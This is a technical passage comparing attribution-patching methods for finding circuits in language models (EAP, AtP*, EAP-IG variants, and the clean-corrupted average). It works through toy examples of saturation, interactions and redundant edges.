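Hanna and colleagues found that EAP scores in GPT-2 small correlated significantly with exact scores on all six of their tasks. EAP-IG scores correlated more strongly, above 0.8 on every task, but their average error was not consistently lower. The error per edge looked small for both methods, but it adds up over thousands of edges.

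Nanda had earlier compared node estimates with exact patching on IOI, also in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention weights. They were bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP (MLP 0). Nanda attributes this partly to the size of the patch. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so a patch behaves almost linearly if it is small compared with the rest of the stream.

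A toy calculation based on one by Kramár and colleagues shows why the size of the patch matters. Suppose normalisation rescales every vector to length 1, and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The true output is (0, 1), but the linear estimate is (1, 1), because it extrapolates from a very small step in the same direction, which would barely change the first component. If the patch instead replaces (1, 0) with (1, 0.1), the estimate is (1, 0.1), close to the true output of about (0.995, 0.0995). Treating the scaling factor as fixed, as Nanda does, gives the exact answer for the large patch, but Kramár and colleagues calculate that this mostly increases the error for small ones.

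A single edge usually carries a small part of the residual stream, which supports Nanda's expectation that the approximation works better for edges than for nodes. Edges from the embeddings and MLP 0 are likely exceptions. Nanda argues that embeddings represent discrete tokens, so points between them need not be meaningful inputs, and that MLP 0 in GPT-2 small acts much like an extension of the embeddings. EAP scores the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 too low, which contributes to the method's failure on subject-verb agreement.

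The embeddings and MLP 0 together have 853 outgoing edges in GPT-2 small, under 3% of the total, so one could patch these edges exactly and use EAP for the rest.

The linear estimate's errors are sometimes useful. In the IOI circuit, exact patching can understate the importance of a name mover because backup heads compensate when it is patched. Nanda points out that the backup heads' response is strongly nonlinear between the two endpoints, so a linear estimate can still give the name mover a large score. That score is wrong as an estimate of the patch's effect, but it helps identify a head that takes part in the task.

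### AtP\*: recomputed attention and dropped gradients

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\*, a version of attribution patching for nodes that makes two changes to address saturated attention and cancellation without averaging over a path.

The first correction, the QK fix, applies to queries and keys. To score a query, it combines the query's corrupted value with the clean keys, reruns the softmax and records the change in each attention weight. It then multiplies these changes by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights, so it linearises only the part of the network after the softmax. In the sigmoid example, if the metric's gradient with respect to the attention weight is 2, ordinary attribution patching gives −0.015 × 2 = −0.03, while the QK fix gives −0.498 × 2 ≈ −1.0.

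Keys are harder to handle because each key affects the attention weights at every later token. The compute needed for a direct calculation would grow with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that changing one token's score leaves the weights on all the others in the same proportions. The whole fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

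The second change, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. It runs a backward pass for each of the model's L layers, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the L resulting estimates and divides by L − 1, because blocking a node's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the model has 12 layers, and the indirect effect of the node with estimated effects of +1.00 and −0.99 passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10, which equals the true effect only by coincidence. GradDrop is meant to stop the node from disappearing from the ranking, and its scores don't show whether an effect is positive or negative.

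Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find the most important nodes and confirm them by exact patching. On a prompt about cities and countries, both changes made the method miss fewer important attention nodes, and the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement. GradDrop recovered some MLP neurons that ordinary attribution patching had ranked far too low. Its benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often do not cancel on another. They therefore recommend the full method for single prompt pairs, the QK fix alone for attention nodes over a dataset, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons over a dataset.

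These tests concern how nodes are ranked, and Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how closely the estimated effects match the true ones. They also did not measure how often unimportant nodes received high scores. AtP\* did notably worse on IOI when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, and they could not explain why.

The QK fix also corrects only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds into, so it doesn't correct for saturation later in the network. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from these later parts. Across three model families, they found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. But that figure comes from a formula for MLP neurons,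 while AtP\* recomputes the softmax in full, so the result does not measure how well the QK fix works.

### From nodes to edges

Kramár and colleagues also extended these ideas to edges. For an edge into a query or key, they compute how the sender's corrupted output would change the attention scores, rerun the softmax, and multiply the changes in the attention weights by their gradients. A similar fix for edges into an MLP recomputes its neurons' activation function.

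The QK fix requires more arithmetic because the softmax is nonlinear. EAP can multiply every sender's difference by one stored gradient, but the fix needs a new softmax calculation for each edge. By their formula, edges into queries and keys take about (T + 1)/2 times as many multiplications for a short prompt of T tokens. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, that means eight times as many for 20,880 of the 32,491 edges. The number of forward and backward passes does not grow with the number of edges, so the method should still take far less compute than exact patching.

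The AtP* paper leaves GradDrop out of the edge version of its method. GradDrop would multiply much of the computation by up to (L + 1)/2, and the paper argues that edges need it less because, for an edge (u, v), the separate scores of the edges leaving v can reveal the paths that cancel. This helps a researcher who examines the graph, but it does not correct the score of (u, v), so a procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring edges could still discard that edge.

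Kramár and colleagues calculated how much compute these edge methods need but ran no experiments with them. Given their results for nodes, the QK fix would plausibly recover important edges into queries and keys, but those results do not show how many edges EAP misses for this reason, or whether recovering them would make a circuit more faithful.

Edin and colleagues tested a different softmax correction on EAP's edges. Like RelP, it keeps EAP's formula but changes the gradient by altering the rules of the backward pass. It flattens the softmax during that pass to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together, so the edge scores no longer estimate the effect of patching one edge.

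## Averaging the gradient along a path

At the saturated edge, the gradient is 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one. Averaging the gradient over all the edge's values in between gives the right score, which neither endpoint gradient does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this method, called integrated gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They designed it to find which pixels of an image or words of a sentence a prediction depends on, and Hanna and colleagues adapted it to edges.

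### Integrated gradients

Let F be a network with a single output, x the input to explain, and x′ a baseline, an input that represents the absence of whatever x contains. For images the baseline might be a black picture. The points x′ + α(x − x′) form a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), and the attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

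The integral is the average gradient along the line, so the formula has the same form as EAP's, a difference times a gradient.

In the one-edge example, M = min(2z, 1), and z is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The gradient is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1. EAP measures the change from clean to corrupted, so the score is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, the same as exact patching. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function, on a different scale, to show how a gradient taken only at the input can fail.

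IG also satisfies the completeness axiom:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This follows from the chain rule. As α rises, each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. The function may have corners, as M does, provided it is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, because each attribution is then a share of a known total.

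Completeness implies a weaker axiom, sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. EAP violates sensitivity when it gives the saturated edge a score of 0. IG also gives zero to features that the function ignores, and it is linear, so the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions. It also gives identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. This last axiom has no direct counterpart for edges, because two such networks can have different edges, and a circuit is meant to describe the edges.

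Paths other than the straight line can also satisfy completeness. For example, suppose the metric is AND, M = ab, and a and b both go from 0 to 1. On the straight line both equal α, so the gradient with respect to a is b = α, which averages 1/2, and each input gets an attribution of 1/2. If a moves first while b stays at 0, the gradient with respect to a is 0, so a gets an attribution of 0. Then b moves while a is 1, and b gets an attribution of 1. The total is 1 on both paths, but the second gives two interchangeable inputs different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives such inputs equal attributions.

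That result leaves open which path is right. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics averages the attributions over every order in which the inputs could move. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG attributes the whole change to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley–Shubik attributes 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, adds that every proof of IG's uniqueness assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path.

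### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP has almost the same formula as an older method for scoring input tokens, which multiplies the change in a token's embedding by a gradient. IG had already fixed that method's problem with flat gradients, so they applied the same fix to EAP. With x and x′ now standing for the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the EAP-IG (inputs) score is

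score(u, v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, 2, …, m

Here ∇ᵥM(…) is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on the embeddings in the brackets, and m is the number of steps.

The blending has to happen in the embeddings because no word lies halfway between "keys" and "key", but the model can process a vector halfway between their embeddings. In the IOI example, only one name differs, so the path moves that token's embedding from "Sally" to "John" and leaves the others unchanged. The model then computes every later activation from the blended embeddings.

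The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its embeddings and every node's output.
2. Do the same for the clean prompt.
3. For each k from 1 to m, blend the embeddings, with a weight of k/m on the clean ones and the rest on the corrupted ones. Run the model on the blend, then run a backward pass from the metric.
4. Average the m gradients at each receiving input.
5. Multiply each sender's change in output by the averaged gradient, as in EAP, and average the scores over prompt pairs.

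Hanna and colleagues estimate that EAP-IG in theory takes m times as long as EAP. The ratio can be slightly lower, because the corrupted prompt needs only one run and the last blend is the clean prompt, so steps 2 and 3 can share a run. With m = 5, that leaves six forward and five backward passes, equivalent to about 16 forward passes, or four times as many as EAP needs.

EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence from the clean model as its metric, because the divergence's gradient is zero on the clean input but generally not on the other blends. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on five blends. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the right answer's logit is that answer's probability on the blend minus its probability in the clean run. The five derivatives are −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and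 0, which average −0.2.

The resulting scores can be useful for ranking, but they are poor estimates of how much a patch changes the divergence. If corrupting an edge into the output raises this logit by 0.5, EAP-IG predicts that the divergence will change by −0.1. The true change is about +0.02, and a decrease is impossible because the divergence starts at zero and cannot be negative. If corrupting another edge lowers the logit by 0.5, the prediction is +0.1, but the true change is again about +0.02. Ranking by absolute value treats the two edges as equally important, which is nearly what exact patching would do.

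### A fixed difference and a moving activation

EAP-IG averages the gradient as IG does, but it keeps EAP's fixed difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ. This doesn't affect the result for an input, because the input moves along the line at a constant rate. But a hidden activation may change quickly on one part of the path and slowly on another.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, worked out the version of IG that follows the activation. Their score for a neuron y, which they call its conductance, is the part of every input's attribution that flows through y:

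conductance(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified this expression. Each input moves at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ is dy/dα, the rate at which y itself moves. This leaves

conductance(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

The same reasoning applies to an edge. Writing zᵤ(α) for u's output on the blend at α, and putting a minus sign in front because edge scores run from clean to corrupted, we can compare the two formulas:

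exact path integral: −∫₀¹ ∇ᵥM · (dzᵤ/dα) dα

EAP-IG with many steps: −(zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵥM dα

The exact integral gives more weight to gradients at points where u's output is changing fast. EAP-IG averages the gradients with equal weight, then multiplies by the total change in u's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call EAP-IG's path integral "misspecified", but consider it a reasonable approximation if the output changes at a fairly constant rate. The two formulas differ by the covariance, along the path, between the gradient and the output's rate of change, which is zero if either is constant.

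The gap appears in the one-edge example if z = α², so that the activation moves slowly at first and then speeds up. The exact integral is still −1, because the gradient is 2 until z reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. But z does not reach 0.5 until α is about 0.71, so the gradient is 2 for 71% of the path. Its average is 1.41, and EAP-IG gives a score of −1.41. If instead z = √α, the activation reaches 0.5 at α = 0.25, and the score is −0.5. Taking more steps does not help, because EAP-IG converges to these values.

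EAP-IG therefore need not satisfy completeness. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' version of the axiom, the conductances in any one hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). In a transformer, signals can bypass a layer through the residual stream, so the sum must instead be taken over a set of edges that every route from input to output crosses exactly once. The edges into the output form such a set, and so do the edges out of the embeddings. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the exact path integrals in each set would add up to 0.03 − 3.80 = −3.77, the corrupted score minus the clean one.

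For the edges out of the embeddings, EAP-IG approaches the exact integral as the number of steps grows, because the embeddings do move at a constant rate. Its scores for those 445 edges will therefore add up to −3.77, but its scores for the edges into the output may not, however many steps it takes. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users of IG to check the sum of the attributions and take more steps if it is off. With EAP-IG, that check is reliable only for the edges out of the embeddings.

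One could remove the discrepancy without extra passes through the model. Shrikumar and colleagues approximate conductance by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, then summing the products. EAP-IG's runs on blended prompts already compute those activations, so the only added work is a matrix multiplication at every step instead of one at the end. But Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks of gradient attribution do not include conductance, and it remains unclear whether conductance would yield better circuits.

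Multiplying the averaged gradient by a fixed difference is still better than using the averaged gradient alone, as an earlier measure called internal influence does. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a hidden unit that equals −x and passes its value to the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the unit's internal influence is +1. Multiplying by the unit's change, −1, gives −1, which matches the change in the output.

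### How many steps, and where

In practice a sum over m points replaces the integral, and the choice of points affects the result. For the one-edge example, with z moving at a constant rate, the options are:

| Gradient taken at | Values of z | Gradients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt (EAP) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Five right endpoints | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | −0.8 |
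| Five left endpoints | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | −1.2 |
| Four midpoints | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Whole line (exact integral) | 0 to 1 | 2, then 0 | −1 |

Hanna and colleagues' formula uses right endpoints, so it always includes the clean prompt and never the fully corrupted one. They tested nine values of m from 2 to 50 on IOI, Greater-Than and Gender-Bias. With two steps, the circuits for Greater-Than were unfaithful, and the results on IOI resembled EAP's. This is unsurprising, because half the weight then falls on the clean gradient, the only one EAP uses. With three or more steps, the circuits were about equally faithful on all three tasks. They chose m = 5 to leave a margin for error.

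Five steps is a small number for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that a clean and a corrupted prompt may produce much more similar activations than a photograph and a black image, so there is less curvature to capture. The second is that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding circuits. This second reason fits with the mismatch between EAP-IG and the exact path integral, because extra steps bring the sum closer to a quantity that is also an approximation.

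Papers disagree about whether EAP-IG with one step is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues say it is, which is correct for right endpoints because the only point is then the clean prompt. Arora and colleagues say it is not in the MIB benchmark, because the single gradient comes from the corrupted prompt, as it does in a sum over left endpoints. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives the formula with left endpoints and m = 5, while *Beyond Patching* gives it with right endpoints. For any m, the two averages differ by 1/m times the gap between the clean and corrupted gradients, so the difference shrinks as m grows. In the table, it is 2/5 = 0.4, the distance between −0.8 and −1.2.

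Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step avoids favouring either prompt. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used ten midpoints in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a study of vectors that make a model refuse or comply when added to its activations. They point out that doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter with midpoints but only to about half with endpoints, although both take the same amount of compute.

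Those rates apply when the gradient changes smoothly. In the one-edge example, the gradient jumps from 2 to 0, and four midpoints give the exact answer only because the jump is halfway along the path, with two points on each side. If the metric were min(2.5z, 1), the jump would be at z = 0.4, and the same four midpoints would give −1.25 instead of −1. A more accurate integral also doesn't fix the mismatch between the gradient and the moving activation.

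### Agreement with exact patching

Averaging the gradient along a path can recover an exact patching score, but only if no other activation is changed along the path. Zhang and Wang change one attention head's activation from clean to corrupted while keeping all the other heads at their clean values, and average the gradient along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is that head's exact effect. But this takes a separate set of passes for every head. Applying it to edges would need more compute than exact patching, which takes one forward pass per edge.

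EAP-IG saves compute by using a single path on which everything moves together. Zhang and Wang object that the scores from such a path mix in interactions between components. They describe a version of EAP-IG that blends activations, but the objection applies equally to blended inputs. The AND and OR metrics make the difference clear. If senders a and b both move evenly from 0 to 1, the scores for either edge are:

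| Metric | Exact patch into the clean run | EAP | EAP-IG with many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: M = ab | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| OR: M = a + b − ab | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

EAP-IG does not match exact patching on either metric, unlike EAP. Its scores for the two edges add up to −1, the full change in the metric, whereas the exact scores add up to −2 for AND and 0 for OR. So there is no general reason to expect EAP-IG to approximate patching better than EAP, since it has an advantage when saturation is the main problem but a disadvantage when the main problem is interactions.

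Experiments on other kinds of network had similar results. In an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared importance scores with the effect of removing filters one at a time. The correlation with those effects was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the gradient times the activation. They had expected this test to favour the gradient, since removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of a layer's neurons together and found that conductance and a single gradient predicted the effect about equally well. *FlyHack* (2026) tested every connection of a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. When it replaced connections with counterfactual values, the rank correlations on two behaviours were 0.81 and 0.76 for EAP, compared with 0.64 and 0.12 for integrated gradients.

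The direct evidence on language models comes from Hanna and colleagues, who compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the exact scores than EAP's did, though its errors were about as large. But when they ranked the edges by absolute score, EAP-IG's ranking had a lower Kendall correlation with the exact ranking than EAP's did.

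A higher Pearson correlation can go with a lower Kendall correlation because the two give weight to different edges. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few largest scores. Kendall correlation counts pairs of edges, taking the share that two rankings put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. Most edges score close to zero, so most of the pairs it counts are pairs of unimportant edges. Here is an invented example with five edges, using absolute scores:

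| | Exact score | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Edge 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Edge 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Edge 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Pearson correlation with exact | | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| Kendall correlation with exact | | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Estimate A scores the most important edge far too low, as EAP does at a saturated edge, but gets everything else right. Estimate B misorders the three edges that hardly matter. A researcher choosing one edge for a circuit would do better with B, despite its lower Kendall correlation.

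Hanna and colleagues therefore looked at the top of the ranking. For each n up to 400, they measured the share of exact patching's top n edges that also appeared in each method's top n. EAP-IG generally had the higher overlap only for n below about 50. This advantage is narrow because 50 edges are 0.15% of the model's edges, while the circuits they were looking for contain 1–2%, or roughly 325 to 650 edges.

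Their explanation is that EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits because it scores a few critical edges correctly, even though its overall ranking is no more accurate. Both the data and the mechanism fit this explanation. Saturation makes EAP underrate edges with large effects, and a circuit missing one of these edges can fail regardless of what else it contains. On subject-verb agreement, for example, EAP misses the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0, which EAP-IG ranks highly. This is also one of the edges for which EAP-IG matches the exact path integral, given enough steps.

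On some tasks, however, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than circuits built from the exact patching scores, so closeness to exact patching cannot be the whole explanation. The shared path may help in those cases, because a faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once and EAP-IG's gradients come from runs in which many activations are already partly corrupted. With the OR metric, exact patching gives both senders a score of zero, so a circuit built from its scores could leave out both and lose the behaviour. EAP-IG gives each −0.5 and would be more likely to keep them. Hanna and colleagues did not test whether the shared path helps in this way, and their correlations cannot separate its effect from that of correcting a few saturated edges.

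## Interpolating inputs, internal activations or only the endpoints

EAP-IG (inputs) blends the embeddings of the two prompts, which changes every later activation. Other methods blend activations inside the network, either one layer at a time or everywhere at once. The alternative that requires the least compute averages the gradients at the two prompts, with no blending. These methods differ mainly in how much of the network changes while the gradient is taken, which affects how they score edges that work together or can replace each other.

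### One layer at a time

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the activation version independently of EAP-IG (inputs). Its nodes are features, which are smaller than attention heads. A feature is a direction in an activation found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few such directions. To score a node, the method runs the model on the clean prompt with the node's activation set to each of ten blends of its clean and corrupted values, then combines the gradients.

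Hanna and colleagues write the same idea for edges. The EAP-IG (activations) score is

score(u, v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥM(clean prompt, with u's output set to z′ᵤ + (k/m)(zᵤ − z′ᵤ)), summed over k = 1, 2, …, m

This edge score adapts the method of Marks and colleagues, who score edges with a single gradient at the clean prompt and integrate only when they score nodes.

If one activation changes and all the others that don't depend on it keep their clean values, the average gradient times the change converges to the exact patching effect, as it does for Zhang and Wang's attention heads. This fits what Marks and colleagues found when they compared estimated and exact effects on 30 subject-verb agreement prompts in Pythia-70M. A single gradient was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integration made the estimates considerably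 more accurate.

Setting u's output to a blend changes the signal on every edge that leaves u. The scores of those edges therefore add up to the exact effect of patching all of u, but each edge's score may differ from the effect of patching that edge alone.

Separate runs for every node would also take too long, so nodes that don't feed into one another share runs. All the heads in one layer can share runs, for example, but a head and a later MLP cannot. The number of passes grows with the number of steps times the depth of the network, whereas for EAP-IG (inputs) it grows only with the number of steps. GPT-2 small has 25 sequential stages (the embeddings, 12 layers of heads and 12 MLPs), so five steps per stage take 125 forward and 125 backward passes.

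When runs are shared, heads in the same layer are interpolated together, so their scores include their joint effects. Heads in different layers are still interpolated separately.

### All edges at once

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, released the auto_circuit library, under the name AutoCircuit. Their paper does not discuss an integrated-gradient method, but Hanna and colleagues found one in the code. The library's documentation, auto_circuit's *Mask gradient*, describes how it works. Every edge has a mask value α and carries the same blend as in the earlier derivation of EAP:

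zᵤ + α(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)

The library sets all the masks to the same value α, raises α from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n, and combines each mask's gradients across the steps. The gradient at α = 0 alone gives the EAP score.

Here zᵤ is u's output in the current run, which already reflects the partly corrupted signals that reached u. The corruption therefore compounds from layer to layer, which distorts the scores even in a linear model, where EAP is exact.

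In the toy model from earlier, u's output falls by 2 and reaches the metric directly and through v, which doubles its input. When every mask is set to α, the edge from v to the output transmits a fraction 1 − α of any change in v. The gradient at v's input is then 2(1 − α) instead of 2. This gradient averages 1 over the path, so the edge (u, v) scores −2 × 1 = −2.

| Edge | Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG (inputs) | AutoCircuit variant |
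|---|---|---|
| u to v | −4 | −2 |
| v to output | −4 | −2 |
| u to output | −2 | −2 |

The AutoCircuit scores add up to −6, the full difference between the corrupted and clean metrics, because the variant divides each route's effect among its edges. In a linear chain of n edges, each edge gets 1/n of the effect, although corrupting any one of them would remove all of it. The variant therefore tends to underrate edges on long routes compared with those that lead straight to the output. Hanna and colleagues make the related objection that blending nodes in the same run gives exact results only if the nodes don't depend on one another.

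Papers don't always make clear which version they used. Hanna and colleagues interpolate between embeddings, but *MINAR* (2026), which looks for circuits in graph neural networks, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, both cite them for EAP-IG while describing a path between clean and corrupted activations. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also writes the formula with interpolated activations, but says it follows their implementation. The notation may have contributed partly to the confusion, since the original formula uses z for the embeddings and zᵤ for a node's output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes plain EAP as a gradient at a mask value of zero, which is auto_circuit's terminology, so its ten-step EAP-IG may be the AutoCircuit variant.

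### Only the two endpoints

Hanna and colleagues needed only a few steps to find faithful circuits, which raised the question of whether the intermediate blends mattered at all. At Nanda's suggestion, they tested the clean-corrupted average:

score(u, v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ½[∇ᵥM(clean) + ∇ᵥM(corrupted)]

Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints of the path is the trapezoid rule with a single interval. The rule approximates the area under a curve, here the gradient along the path, by the area under a straight line joining the curve's endpoints.

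EAP already runs the model on both prompts, so the average needs only one more backward pass. The table gives the compute for one prompt pair on GPT-2 small, with five steps for methods that use them. A backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Clean-corrupted average | 2 | 2 | 6 |
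| EAP-IG (inputs) | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| AutoCircuit variant | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 127 | 125 | 377 |

Starting each run at the blended layer would roughly halve the compute for EAP-IG (activations). Even without this change, the method needs far fewer passes than the 32,491 required for exact patching.

The trapezoid rule is exact if the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path, as it does for the AND and OR metrics from earlier, M = ab and M = a + b − ab. For both metrics, the full path integral and the clean-corrupted average give each edge −0.5. Five-step EAP-IG gives −0.6 for AND and −0.4 for OR, because its points include the clean prompt but not the fully corrupted one. Two-step EAP-IG uses the same number of gradients as the clean-corrupted average but gives −0.75 and −0.25, which ranks the AND edges well above the OR edges.

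However, averaging the gradients at the two endpoints does not account for where the gradient changes between them. For the saturated edge with M = min(2z, 1), the clean-corrupted average gives the correct score of −1, but only because the gradient changes exactly halfway. If the metric is min(4z, 1), the true score is still −1, but the endpoint gradients are 0 and 4, so the average gives −2, while five-step EAP-IG gives −0.8.

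Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients is least accurate when the metric is flat at both endpoints. Suppose an attention head switches from one token to another between the prompts, so that the first token's input to the earlier sigmoid falls from 6 to −6 and its attention weight falls by 0.995. The slope is about 0.0025 at both endpoints, so the average gives an estimated change of −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03. If the input changes at a constant rate along the interpolation path, five steps give −0.98.

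### Edges that back each other up

The methods also disagree about redundancy. Suppose two edges carry z₁ and z₂, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is

M = min(z₁ + z₂, 1)

Either edge alone is enough to keep M at 1. Corrupting the first edge takes M from min(2, 1) to min(1, 1), which are both 1, so the edge's exact score is 0. The second edge's exact score is 0 for the same reason. Integrating along one edge while the other stays clean also gives 0, because M stays at 1 along the whole path.

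On the joint straight path, both edges equal α and the metric is min(2α, 1). The gradient for each edge is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5 and each edge scores (0 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, the effect of corrupting both edges. Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients also gives each edge −0.5, since the gradient is 0 at the clean prompt and 1 at the corrupted one.

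With ten interchangeable edges, the metric becomes min(z₁ + … + z₁₀, 1), and these methods no longer agree:

| Method | Each of two edges | Each of ten edges |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG (activations), senders all in different layers | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG (activations), senders all in one layer | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), many steps | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), five steps | −0.4 | 0 |
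| Clean-corrupted average | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The activation version scores the edges differently depending on where the senders are, although the edges play the same role. Five-step EAP-IG misses all ten edges because its first blend is already 20% clean, and the metric is flat by then. The clean-corrupted average finds them but exaggerates their importance. Their scores average −0.5 and add up to −5, although the metric can fall by only 1. An edge that alone accounts for a drop of 0.4 would rank below all ten.

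A score of 0 is correct as a measure of whether the model needs a particular edge when everything else works. But, as with the OR metric, a circuit built from such scores may leave out both edges, and M then falls to 0 in a faithfulness test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this problem affects any method that intervenes on components one at a time, and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Researchers can prune many networks without significant loss in performance, which is a sign of this redundancy.

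The joint path's −0.5 is therefore the more useful score for a faithfulness test. It would lead a search to keep both edges, although the smallest faithful circuit needs only one. A ranking that gives interchangeable edges equal scores cannot show that only one of them is needed. ACDC can find the one-edge circuit. It would remove the first edge it tests, because M stays at 1, and then keep the second.

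A circuit is called complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom. A complete circuit therefore contains both edges. Marks and colleagues measure completeness by disabling the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. A circuit with only the first edge fails this test because the second edge keeps M at 1 when the first is disabled.

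*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the earlier AND and OR examples to whole circuits. It adds the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently, so patching in either direction recovers all its edges. Most circuit discovery methods patch only into the clean run, so they cannot recover every edge of an OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) builds circuits by patching in both directions to distinguish the three gate types.

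The clean-corrupted average already requires the gradients for both directions, so comparing the two scores before averaging them could help make the same distinction without extra computation. An AND edge has a nonzero score only at the clean prompt, an OR edge only at the corrupted prompt, and an ADDER edge at both. Their averages are −0.5, −0.5 and −1, so averaging hides the difference between AND and OR edges. It can also make an edge look unimportant if its two scores have opposite signs. In the earlier two-sender example, the edge from w scored +0.2 with the clean gradient and −0.3 with the corrupted one, for an average of −0.05.

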